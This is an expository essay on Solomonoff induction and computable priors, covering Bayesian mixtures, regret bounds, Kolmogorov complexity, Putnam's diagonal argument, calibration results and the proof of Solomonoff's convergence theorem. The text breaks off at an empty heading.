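# Computable priors and Martin-Löf randomness: what a universal induction agent can and cannot learn

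## Predicting a sequence when the source is unknown

Universal induction, also called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of prediction when the forecaster knows almost nothing about the source of the data. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed it in the early 1960s. He treated every computer program as a hypothesis about the source, gave shorter programs more initial weight, and used the rules of probability to update the weights as data came in.

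Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with partly solving an old problem of Bayesian statistics, how to choose a starting probability for each hypothesis, because one "universal" distribution can stand in for any computable one and give almost the same predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this distribution offers much guidance to people who build learning programs, because no computer can calculate it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a predictor using this distribution provably learns, and how far any program could carry out its calculations.

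### The task

Bits arrive one at a time. Before each bit, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1, using only the earlier bits. Two symbols are enough, since text, images and measurements can all be encoded in binary.

A hypothesis about the source is a *measure*, which is a function μ that gives, for every finite string of bits, the probability that the sequence begins with that string. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string x is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions, μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, the string 110 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Measures can also describe sources unlike coins. One measure puts probability 1 on the sequence 010101…, and Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give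 the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random.

A measure μ predicts a 1 after the string x with *conditional probability* μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). Conversely, multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities together gives a measure, so the terms "measure" and "predictor" are nearly interchangeable. The exception is a string of probability 0, after which the conditional probability is undefined because the denominator is 0.

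The usual score for a prediction is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives about 0.15 bits, 0.1 gives about 3.3 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor μ's total loss on a string x is −log₂ μ(x).

No predictor keeps this loss low on every sequence. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, illustrates this with an adversarial source that always produces a bit to which the predictor gave probability 0.5 or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit per round, so it would have done no worse by always giving both outcomes probability 0.5. Any positive result must therefore be more limited, and Gács and Vitányi describe two kinds. One can restrict the sources to some wide class and prove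 that the method succeeds on those, or allow any source and prove that the method does nearly as well as every predictor in some wide class. The natural measure for the second kind of result is *regret*, one predictor's total log loss minus another's on the same string.

### Bayesian mixtures

Suppose a forecaster has a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, finite or infinite, and does not know which of them describes the source. She gives each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

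$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

A *Bayesian mixture* is a weighted average of the hypotheses' probability measures, and is itself a measure. To predict the next bit, the agent divides the probability the mixture gives to the sequence extended by that bit by the probability it gives to the sequence so far. This is equivalent to updating the weights by Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A hypothesis that predicts a single fixed sequence gets weight 0 after its first mistake.

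Suppose a mixture gives weight 0.5 to a fair coin and 0.5 to a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. It first predicts a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If a 1 arrives, the weights become 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and dividing both by their sum of 0.70 gives 0.357 and 0.643. After two more 1s, the weights are 0.146 and 0.854.

| Bits so far | Weight of the fair coin | Weight of the 0.9 coin | Probability of a 1 next |
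|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| 1, 1 | 0.236 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.841 |

Over the three bits the mixture gave the data a probability of 0.427, a total loss of 1.23 bits. The 0.9 coin on its own gave them 0.729, a loss of 0.46 bits. So the mixture's regret against the better hypothesis is 0.77 bits. Further 1s push that figure up, but it never reaches 1 bit, and the reason is general. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every string x and every hypothesis i on the list

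$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

$$\text{regret against } \mu_i \;=\; -\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)}\;\le\;-\log_2 w_i .$$

In the first line, the mixture *dominates* each of its members, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives. The second line is the resulting bound on regret, which in the example is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A mixture of a million equally weighted hypotheses can fall at most 20 bits behind the best of them, however long the sequence is.

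The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from, but it compares the mixture only with its own members, which may all predict poorly. On an unbroken run of 0s, for example, the fair coin in the two-coin mixture loses 1 bit per round and the 0.9 coin loses 3.3. Nearly all the weight therefore moves to the fair coin, and the mixture keeps predicting about 0.5 forever. If the mixture had also included the hypothesis "always 0", even with a weight of one in a thousand, its total loss on the infinite run would have stayed below 10 bits.

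Including extra measures therefore does little harm, while omitting one can do a great deal, which is an argument for leaving out as little as possible. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, points out that dominance holds for any countable class, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all measures is too large to number this way, but the measures that some program can calculate are countable, because programs are finite texts and can be listed in order. The remaining difficulty is calculating the mixture.

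### What programs can and cannot calculate

In 1936, Alan Turing made the idea of a program precise. He imagined a clerk who works on an endless paper tape, following a finite list of basic instructions: read the symbol on this square, write another, move left or right, go to a new instruction. The *Turing machine* is the mathematical version of that clerk. Turing also showed that one such machine, the *universal* machine, can read the instructions of any other from its tape and imitate it, much as a computer runs whatever software is installed on it.

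The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program eventually halts or runs forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Theorists still find it useful to imagine an *oracle*, a device that always answers such questions correctly, and to ask what a machine could calculate with one attached.

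*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the degrees to which real-valued functions can be computed without an oracle.

A function is *computable* if a program can calculate its value to any desired precision. The square root function is computable, and so is the probability of a string under the 0.9 coin.

A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value from below. The program need not be able to compute how far an estimate is from the true value. For example, let h(p) be 1 if program p halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program can estimate h(p) by running p and reporting 0 until p halts, then 1. The estimates are always correct eventually, but a 0 after a billion steps may be final or may change later, and a program that could always determine which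 would solve the halting problem.

A function is *limit computable* if a program's estimates converge to its true value, though they may rise and fall on the way and the rate of convergence is unknown. For example, the difference h(p) − h(q) for two programs p and q is limit computable. Its estimate starts at 0, rises to 1 if p halts, and falls back to 0 if q halts later. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer without knowing whether it has run long enough. Hutter calls computable functions estimable, lower semicomputable ones enumerable, and limit computable ones approximable. He explains that one can get an interval certain to contain the value of an estimable function, but only a guaranteed lower bound for an enumerable one and no guaranteed bound for an approximable one.

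The difference between lower semicomputable and limit computable matters here because a prediction is a ratio, μ(x1)/μ(x). If a program can only approach the two probabilities from below, its estimate of the ratio rises when the estimate of the numerator improves and falls when the estimate of the denominator does. Leike and Hutter proved that the probabilities Solomonoff's universal predictor assigns to strings are lower semicomputable, while the predictions obtained by dividing them are only limit computable.

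### Kolmogorov complexity

A forecaster cannot give equal weights to an infinite list of hypotheses, because the weights would not add up to 1, so it has to favour some over others. Solomonoff proposed favouring those with short descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop. A string of a million 0s has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

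The definition also applies to a measure μ, with K(μ) as the length of the shortest program that computes it. The programs must be *self-delimiting*, which means that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one. If each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a particular program of length n comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At most one valid program can come up, so the probabilities of all valid programs add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. If each measure μ gets weight 2^(−K(μ)), then by the regret bound the mixture falls behind μ by at most K(μ) bits. Scaling the weights up to sum to exactly 1 can only improve this bound.

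No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far gives an upper bound on K(x). But a shorter program that is still running may yet print x, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can always rule this out.

K also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, by the *invariance theorem*. If an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes up c bits, then any program in B can be turned into a program in A that is c bits longer. So for every string, K measured in A exceeds K measured in B by at most c, and the same argument works with the languages exchanged. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but Sterkenburg stresses that it may matter enormously for a particular string. One can design a language in which a two-bit program prints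 an entire encyclopedia, and in general, if the string is fixed first and the languages are chosen afterwards, the difference can be as large as one likes.

### Where the ideas came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s and discussed induction there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to base probability on logic alone. In 1956 he took a manuscript called "An Inductive Inference Machine" to the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. A 1960 technical report contained the central idea, that a sequence with a short description should have a high prior probability. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, the first half of a long two-part paper, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of prediction, one of them equivalent to Bayesian updating with priors derived from the lengths of inputs to a universal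 machine. He admitted that he had few rigorous results about any of them.

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity in 1963–64, starting from questions about information and randomness. Gregory Chaitin in the United States was a third inventor. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's publications apparently received little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968. In 1966, the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf had used the theory of computation to define what it means for an individual infinite sequence to be random. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin found Solomonoff's informal papers difficult to read, but around 1970 he gave the universal predictor its modern form and proved that it dominates every predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal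 Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined the predictor with decision theory to describe an agent that chooses actions as well as making forecasts.

Levin's result bounds the universal predictor's regret against each computable measure, on every sequence. Because regret is relative to a measure, low regret means good prediction only where some computable measure predicts well. Gács and Vitányi also concede that Solomonoff's theorem assumes computable sources, although his formula for predicting them is not computable.

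## Computable measures, and why no computable prior is universal

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the source is computable, meaning that one program can calculate its measure to any precision. Most sources in a statistics textbook qualify. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable source.

### What the class contains

Belot notes in *Mechanical Turkeys* that a measure with all its probability on a single sequence is computable exactly when some program computes that sequence. Computable measures therefore include the source that produces 010101… and the one that produces the binary digits of π. The measure for a coin is computable exactly when the coin's bias is a computable number, such as 0.9, 1/3 or π/4. The last qualifies because, as Lopez-Wild explains in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, algorithms exist that approximate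 π ever more precisely, even though its digits never end. Markov chains, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last bit or the last few, are computable if their probabilities are computable numbers. One example is a chain that repeats its last bit with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches.

Some computable measures adjust their predictions to the data. *Laplace's rule of succession* predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits of which k were 1s. It starts at 1/2, moves to 2/3 after a single 1, and on a long series of coin tosses approaches the coin's bias. A program can calculate exactly the probability that the rule gives to a whole string x of length n with k 1s:

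$$\lambda(x)=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The class excludes the measures for most biases between 0 and 1, because there are uncountably many biases but only countably many programs. If all programs are numbered, one noncomputable bias is the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program that could approximate this number to any precision would solve the halting problem. No program can print the sequence of these digits either.

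### Computable hypotheses and computable priors

A *prior over computable measures* is a mixture in which each hypothesis is computable, while a *computable prior* is a mixture whose own probabilities a program can calculate. The mixture of two coins in the previous section was both. Laplace's rule is a computable prior, but nearly all of its hypotheses are incomputable, because it is the mixture that spreads weight evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. The mixture over all computable measures has computable hypotheses, but its own probabilities are not computable.

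An infinite number of hypotheses does not by itself make the total incomputable. Suppose a program could list measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, with instructions for calculating each, and gave them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The hypotheses after the first k have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so the sum of the first k terms gives the mixture's probability for any string to within 2⁻ᵏ, which makes the mixture computable.

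The difficulty is making the list. A program can easily list all programs, but to pick out those that compute measures, it would have to establish that each one eventually returns an answer for every string. No program can do this in general, because the halting problem is undecidable. Turing's 1936 paper gives a direct argument for sequences. If a program could list every computable infinite sequence of bits, a second program could print the opposite of the first sequence's first bit, the opposite of the second sequence's second bit, and so on. Its output would be a computable sequence that differs from every sequence on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

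So although the computable measures are countable, any list of them that a program can produce leaves some out. This also follows from Putnam's argument. If a program could produce a complete list, the mixture over all computable measures would be computable, but Putnam showed that no computable predictor can do what that mixture does.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Carnap's attempt to derive from logic how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. Solomonoff had taken up the same project. Sterkenburg points out in *The Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Solomonoff's 1964 paper describes the quantity he wants as Carnap's "degree of confirmation" that a given symbol will follow a long sequence.

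Putnam made two demands of any such rule. First, it should eventually detect every computable pattern, so that on any computable sequence the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. Second, it should be computable in a fairly weak sense. After any data, one should be able to compute how many further 1s in a row would bring the probability of another 1 above one half. Later authors usually require the whole rule to be computable instead, which is simpler and makes the proof very short.

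Take any computable predictor and set against it the adversarial source from the previous section, with instructions to produce a 1 whenever the predictor gives both bits one half. Because the predictor is computable, a program can carry out these instructions, so the resulting sequence is computable too. The predictor's probabilities for the correct bit never approach 1, and it loses at least one bit per step, while a predictor that simply follows the instructions loses nothing. (If a program can only approximate the probabilities, it may be unable to establish that one of them is exactly one half. It can still always find a bit with probability below 0.51, which costs the predictor at least 0.97 bits per step.)

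The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule fares as follows.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The sequence is 101010…, and after six bits Laplace's rule has lost 7.13 bits, compared with 6 for always predicting 1/2. The rule uses only the numbers of 1s and 0s so far, not their order. An equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with a 1, fixes this fault, since by the regret bound it loses at most 1 bit in total on 101010…. But the mixture is also computable, so the same instructions produce another computable sequence on which it fails, and the same happens after each further repair of this kind.

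Carnap accepted that the two demands conflict. He kept calculability and gave up the demand that the method detect every computable pattern. To show that this second demand was implausible, he imagined a true hypothesis that at every moment has a simpler rival which also fits the data, so a scientist who prefers simplicity never accepts it. Sterkenburg observes that a Bayesian prior cannot rank hypotheses this way. Its weights add up to 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can weigh as much as the true one.

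Putnam thought that scientists escape the diagonal argument because they invent hypotheses as they go. If they always predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data, they will settle on any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Kevin Kelly and colleagues replied in 1994 that this relies on an outside supply of proposals. A supply that included every computable hypothesis would itself be incomputable, and they asked why Carnap's methods should not have access to it too. Sterkenburg agrees that Putnam found no special weakness in Carnap's approach, since the argument applies to every fixed method, including one that searches for new hypotheses by fixed rules. On his reading, the argument leaves an unattractive choice between accepting that science cannot discover some computable patterns and accepting that science is itself an incomputable process.

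### Two defences of the restriction

If the complete mixture is incomputable anyway, a sceptic may ask why its hypotheses should be computable. One defence of the restriction is that it makes the predictor *reliable*, meaning that its predictions become correct:

1. The data come from a source with a computable measure.
2. The mixture gives every computable measure a positive weight.
3. If the source is on a Bayesian mixture's list, the mixture's predictions converge to the source's own probabilities, with probability 1 according to that source.

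The second premise holds by construction and the third is a theorem, so the dispute is about the first. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defended it in 2011 by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following mechanical rules. They concluded that computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. The philosopher Colin Howson objected to such restrictions, arguing that statisticians routinely work with uncountable families of hypotheses, such as coins of every bias, and that nobody is entitled to ignore these possibilities. Sterkenburg argues that the Church–Turing thesis is the wrong thesis for this purpose because it concerns what people and machines can calculate, while the first premise requires a much stronger claim about what nature can do.

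Physics gives the premise some support. Geroch and Hartle (2018), in *Computability and Physical Theories*, observe that an algorithm can derive predictions from the familiar theories of physics. They recognize that a theory might lack this feature, and examine whether one approach to quantum gravity has it. Even a theory with computable laws may contain a constant whose value is incomputable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

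Schervish's remark also points towards the other defence, which makes no claim about nature. It holds that the mixture is *optimal*, or competitive with any method that anyone could use:

1. Any prediction method that a person or machine could follow is computable.
2. The mixture gives every computable method a positive weight.
3. On every sequence, the mixture's regret against each method on its list stays below a constant.

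So the total loss of any usable method is never more than a fixed number of bits below the mixture's, even on an incomputable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture's predictions may still fail to converge to the correct bits when some method's predictions do, because the bound applies only to running totals of loss.

Hans Reichenbach had defended induction on similar lines in the 1930s. He compared the forecaster to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels out a path with his stick. The man cannot know that the path leads to safety, but if he can get out at all, he will do so by feeling his way along it. Reichenbach's own method was to predict that the frequency observed so far would persist. If the frequency has a limit, this method finds it, and he argued that otherwise no method could succeed. His critics replied that some sequences without a limiting frequency are perfectly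 predictable. For example, in the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the share of 1s never settles, yet a short program predicts every bit. The mixture also does well on this sequence, because that program is on its list.

The first premise of the optimality defence is more plausible than that of the reliability defence, but it also has a gap. During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus called Paul "predicted" the winners of matches by choosing between two marked food containers, and Sterkenburg asks whether Paul is a computable prediction method. If forecasters may consult physical processes, then this premise, like the reliability defence's, depends on whether those processes are computable.

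The more serious problem is that the mixture is not computable, so by the first premise nobody could use it. The defence therefore establishes that an unusable predictor competes with all the usable ones. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg concludes that being reliable or optimal for everything computable conflicts with being computable, and that there can be no universal prediction method. Giving the predictor an oracle for the halting problem only moves the conflict to what is computable with that oracle, where the same diagonal argument applies. Levin tried to avoid the conflict by enlarging the class to lower semicomputable semimeasures, in which some probability may be missing. For those who accept that nature is computable, the reliability defence still holds, but only as a claim about an ideal predictor.

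### Calibration

Statisticians reached similar conclusions in the 1980s using a different standard. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that if a forecaster updates by Bayes's rule, her own prior assigns probability 1 to her being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any prior would be calibrated on every sequence of weather, but he did not rule it out.

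Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For instance, it could be x + 1/2 when the forecast x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when the forecast is higher. It then rains with probability 0.8 on days with a forecast of 0.3, and with probability 0.3 on days with a forecast of 0.7. If the forecaster repeats any forecast indefinitely, the long-run frequency of rain on the days with that forecast will differ from it. The argument applies whether or not the prior is computable.

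Calibration in this simple sense is also too easy to achieve on some sequences. On 101010…, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, even though every odd-numbered day has a 1. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, studied a stricter test, which roughly requires average forecasts to match frequencies on every subsequence that a computable rule can select. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass must eventually agree, so one can regard the values they agree on as the objective probabilities for that sequence, relative to the information the forecasts use.

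Dawid thought that an algorithm that always found these objective probabilities when they exist would essentially solve the problem of induction. In a comment on Oakes's paper, he explained why no such algorithm exists. No single computable method can guarantee valid forecasts, even if the data come from some computable distribution, and no computable method passes the stricter test on every sequence where at least one computable method passes it. Sterkenburg (2017) uses Dawid's words "no universal algorithm" for the lesson that philosophers have generally also drawn from Putnam's argument.

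Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Belot strengthened this in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) by proving that the sequences on which a given system is calibrated form a *meagre* set, meaning that they are rare in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding bits to a string, as many as they like each time. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can force the resulting infinite sequence to fall outside it, whatever the first player does. Bayesian forecasters are certain of being calibrated even though calibration is rare in this sense, and Belot thinks this should worry anyone who equates Bayesian reasoning with rationality.

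How much Belot's theorem should worry forecasters depends on whether meagre sets are unlikely. The sequences in which half the bits are 1s in the long run also form a meagre set, because the second player can keep adding runs of 1s long enough to push the share above 90%. Yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. The theorem shows that a forecaster's confidence in her calibration comes from her prior, but gives no independent reason to expect her to be poorly calibrated.

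### What computable learners can learn

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor misses some computable sequence. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot examines how much a computable learner must miss, even when the data are known to be computable. He first considers programs that read a string and guess the next bit outright. Such a program *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

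Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that a program returning a guess for every string can learn all the sequences in a class exactly when some program can list a collection of computable sequences that includes them. Lenore and Manuel Blum showed in 1975 that these are, in a certain sense, the classes whose members can all be computed quickly. Such a program can therefore learn every sequence that can be computed within some fixed time limit, but no single limit covers all computable sequences.

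Programs that sometimes run forever without guessing can do more. Putnam's construction chooses the opposite of the predictor's answer, so it stalls when no answer comes. In 1975 Karlis Podnieks described a program that exploits this. Given n bits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a numbered list until one reproduces all the bits so far and gives a next bit, which it uses as its guess. A wrong guess eliminates the program responsible, so Podnieks's program makes at most about 20 mistakes in the first million bits. If program number N computes the sequence, an answer is certain to come once there are 2ᴺ bits. The proportion of wrong or missing guesses therefore falls to zero on every computable sequence, though on some sequences the mistakes never stop. While Podnieks's program is still running, its user cannot tell whether an answer will ever come.

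A Bayesian prior learns a sequence *confidently* if the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. Belot proves that a computable prior can confidently learn exactly those classes that an always-answering program can learn. The limits that Bārzdiņš found therefore also apply to confident learning by computable priors.

Under a weaker standard, which Belot calls learning *diffidently*, the prior only has to give the correct bit a probability above one half. By this standard, computable priors can match any guessing program, including the one Podnieks described. Belot's construction starts with a probability of one half for each bit and runs the guessing program. If a guess arrives after k steps, the prior raises the probability of the guessed bit by 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no guess arrives, the probability stays at one half. The prior is computable because a late guess can change the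 probability only slightly.

This prior forecasts poorly by other standards. It never gives any bit a probability above 0.51, so its log loss is at least 0.97 bits per step on every sequence, even one of all 0s. Diffident learning therefore does not avoid Putnam's argument when forecasts are scored by log loss. Belot also shows that much of this weakness is unavoidable. If a computable prior diffidently learns a class too large for always-answering programs to learn, then on some sequences in the class its probabilities must come arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often.

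Learners who know that their data are computable therefore face a dilemma. They can express this knowledge by giving the computable sequences a total probability of 1, but then no computable prior they choose can learn, even diffidently, certain classes that other computable learners can. To learn such classes, they must use a prior that gives the computable sequences a total probability below 1, despite what they know. Belot's main example of such a class consists of *self-describing* sequences, which begin with k 0s and then a 1, where k is the number of a program that computes the entire sequence. A learner can count the 0s and run program k. Belot raises the objection that this looks like a coding trick, and replies that Podnieks's program uses no such trick and still beats every program that always answers.

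One response is to accept the limits. Lopez-Wild argues that norms of rationality should require only what an agent can do in principle, so an agent has no duty to hold degrees of belief that no program could calculate. He adds that most measures used in practice are computable, so working statisticians would have little to change. On this view, failing to learn every computable sequence is not irrational, since no computable agent could learn them all. Still, for each computable sequence that one agent fails to learn, some other computable agent would learn it.

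Another response is to keep the incomputable mixture as an ideal. It gives positive weight to every computable sequence and zero weight to every other individual sequence, and it learns each computable sequence confidently, so Belot's limits on computable priors do not apply to it.

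## The universal predictor and Solomonoff's convergence theorem

A program cannot list the computable measures, because it would have to exclude every program that fails to return an answer. Around 1970 Levin avoided this problem by including those programs, and the resulting mixture is the universal predictor M. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable measure generates the data, M's predictions converge to that measure's probabilities.

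### Levin's construction

To argue that no program can list all computable sequences, Turing reversed the nth bit of the nth sequence, which gives a computable sequence missing from the list. Sterkenburg explains that arguments of this kind fail once the list includes programs that sometimes run forever without answering. If the nth program never produces its nth bit, the program that reverses the bits gets stuck there too, so it can be on the list without contradiction. A program can produce this longer list by listing all programs.

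To apply this to probabilities, Levin described sources as machines with random input. A *monotone machine* reads input bits and writes output bits one at a time, and it cannot erase what it has written. If the input is a series of fair coin tosses, the output is usually random too. A machine that copies its input behaves like a fair coin. A machine that reads its input in pairs, writing 0 for the pair 00 and 1 for any other pair, behaves like a coin that lands 1 three times in four. Every computable measure describes the output of some monotone machine.

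Some monotone machines stop writing. For example, one machine copies 1s from its input until it reads its first 0, which it also copies. If it has copied k 1s, it then runs program number k, and if that program halts, it writes 0s forever. Let ν(x) be the probability that this machine's output begins with x when its input is uniformly random. The output begins with k 1s and a 0 with probability 2^(−(k+1)). If program k halts, the output begins with k 1s and two 0s with the same probability. If program k runs forever, the machine writes nothing after the first 0, so every longer string that begins with k 1s and a 0 has probability 0.

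A *semimeasure* is a function that allows for such losses. It gives the empty string a probability of at most 1, and for every string x

$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\nu(x0)+\nu(x1).$$

The difference between the two sides is the probability that the output stops after x.

No program can compute the ν of this example, because its values could be used to solve the halting problem. But a program can approximate these values from below. It runs the machine on all inputs in parallel, and whenever the machine completes x after reading a new input of length ℓ, the program adds 2^(−ℓ) to its estimate of ν(x). The same procedure works for every monotone machine, so their semimeasures are all lower semicomputable. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure describes the output of some monotone machine.

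A program can therefore list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, by listing all monotone machines. The computable measures are somewhere on this list, and nobody has to determine which entries they are. M is the mixture of the whole list:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-K(i)}\,\nu_i(x).$$

Here K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i, so the weights add up to at most 1. A program can approximate M(x) from below because its estimates of each νᵢ(x) rise over time, as do its estimates of the weights when it finds shorter programs for i. M is also a semimeasure, because it is a weighted sum of semimeasures, and these two properties make it one of the νᵢ.

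Like any mixture, M dominates its members. If K(ν) is the smallest K(i) among the positions i at which ν appears on the list, then M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) for every string x, so M's regret against ν never exceeds K(ν) bits.

### Random programs

M has an equivalent description that mentions no list of hypotheses. A *universal monotone machine* U reads a self-delimiting code for a number i and then imitates the ith monotone machine on the rest of its input. If the whole input consists of fair coin tosses, the probability that U's output begins with x is

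$$M_U(x)=\sum_p 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over every input p of length |p| that makes U complete x with its last bit. A code of length c comes up with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and the remaining tosses then give x the probability νᵢ(x). So feeding random programs to U produces a mixture of all the νᵢ, with weights that depend on the lengths of their codes.

The mixture covers random sources even though all the programs are deterministic. To imitate the coin that lands 1 three times in four, U reads the code of the machine that reads bits in pairs, then runs that machine on the remaining tosses.

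Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the same quantity by counting. He treats all inputs of some large length as equally likely and finds the share that make the machine print x. If a 20-bit program prints x, one in 2²⁰ of these inputs begins with that program, whereas a 100-bit program accounts for only one in 2¹⁰⁰. Simple strings therefore get high probabilities even though every input counts equally.

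Defenders of universal induction often justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, by citing this link between short programs and high probability. Sterkenburg questions how much the link explains. In 2017 he proved that feeding universal machines fair coin tosses yields exactly the same collection of predictors as feeding them bits from almost any other computable measure, or as mixing the semimeasures directly with computable weights. With a biased coin, an input's length alone does not determine its probability. The proof of Solomonoff's theorem uses only dominance, which all these predictors share.

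### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a computable measure μ generates the sequence. Write x₍<t₎ for the bits before bit t, and E for the average over the sequences that μ generates, each weighted by its probability. Solomonoff's theorem is the bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, adds a constant to the right-hand side because he defines M by random input. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) does not need this constant.

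The proof first bounds the *divergence*, which is the extra log loss that M can expect on bit t compared with μ:

$$d_t=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(b\mid x_{<t})}{M(b\mid x_{<t})}.$$

With natural logarithms, one bit of loss counts as ln 2, or about 0.693. A string's probability is the product of the successive conditional probabilities, so the expected divergences of the first n bits add up to the expected logarithm of a single ratio. Dominance limits that ratio to at most 2^(K(μ)). Hence for every n

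$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[d_t]=\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right]\le K(\mu)\ln 2,$$

where x₍₁:ₙ₎ stands for the first n bits.

The remaining step is *Pinsker's inequality*, which converts divergence into squared error. Let p be μ's probability that the next bit is a 1, and q be M's. For two outcomes the inequality is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\ge\;2(p-q)^2 .$$

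To prove it, we fix p and subtract the right side from the left. The difference is 0 when q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. Because M is only a semimeasure, it may give the bit 0 a probability smaller than 1 − q, but this can only increase dₜ.

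So each squared error is at most half the divergence on that bit, and the total expected squared error is at most half of K(μ) ln 2, which completes the proof. Because the total is finite, the error tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with μ-probability 0, and *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) constructs random sequences on which some universal semimeasures fail to converge.

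### What the bound allows

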